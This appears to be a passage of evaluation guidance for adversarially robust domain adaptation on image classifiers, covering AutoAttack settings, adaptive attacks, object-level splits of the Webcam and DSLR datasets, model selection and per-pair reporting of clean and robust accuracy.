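The tester should attack each final network directly, using the true labels and the full defence. The network's internal statistics should be held constant so that its prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch. Running AutoAttack at both 2/255 and 8/255 would link the two main groups of published results. Unusual defences also need an adaptive attack. An image should count as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly both clean and under every attack, so that robust accuracy can't exceed clean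 accuracy.

Testers should split Webcam and DSLR images by object, not at random. Because the resulting test sets are small, they should repeat the experiment with different objects held out and publish the number of test images with each result. They should select models using only source labels, or else a stated number of target labels from images outside the test set. When Amazon is the target, results on cleaned labels would show how many of the remaining errors come from the network rather than from wrong labels.

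Each comparison also needs to use the same pretrained backbone for every method and include source-only adversarial training and plain pseudo-label training as baselines. Papers should report clean and robust accuracy from the same run, separately for each source-target pair, because an average can hide a pair on which the attack failed.
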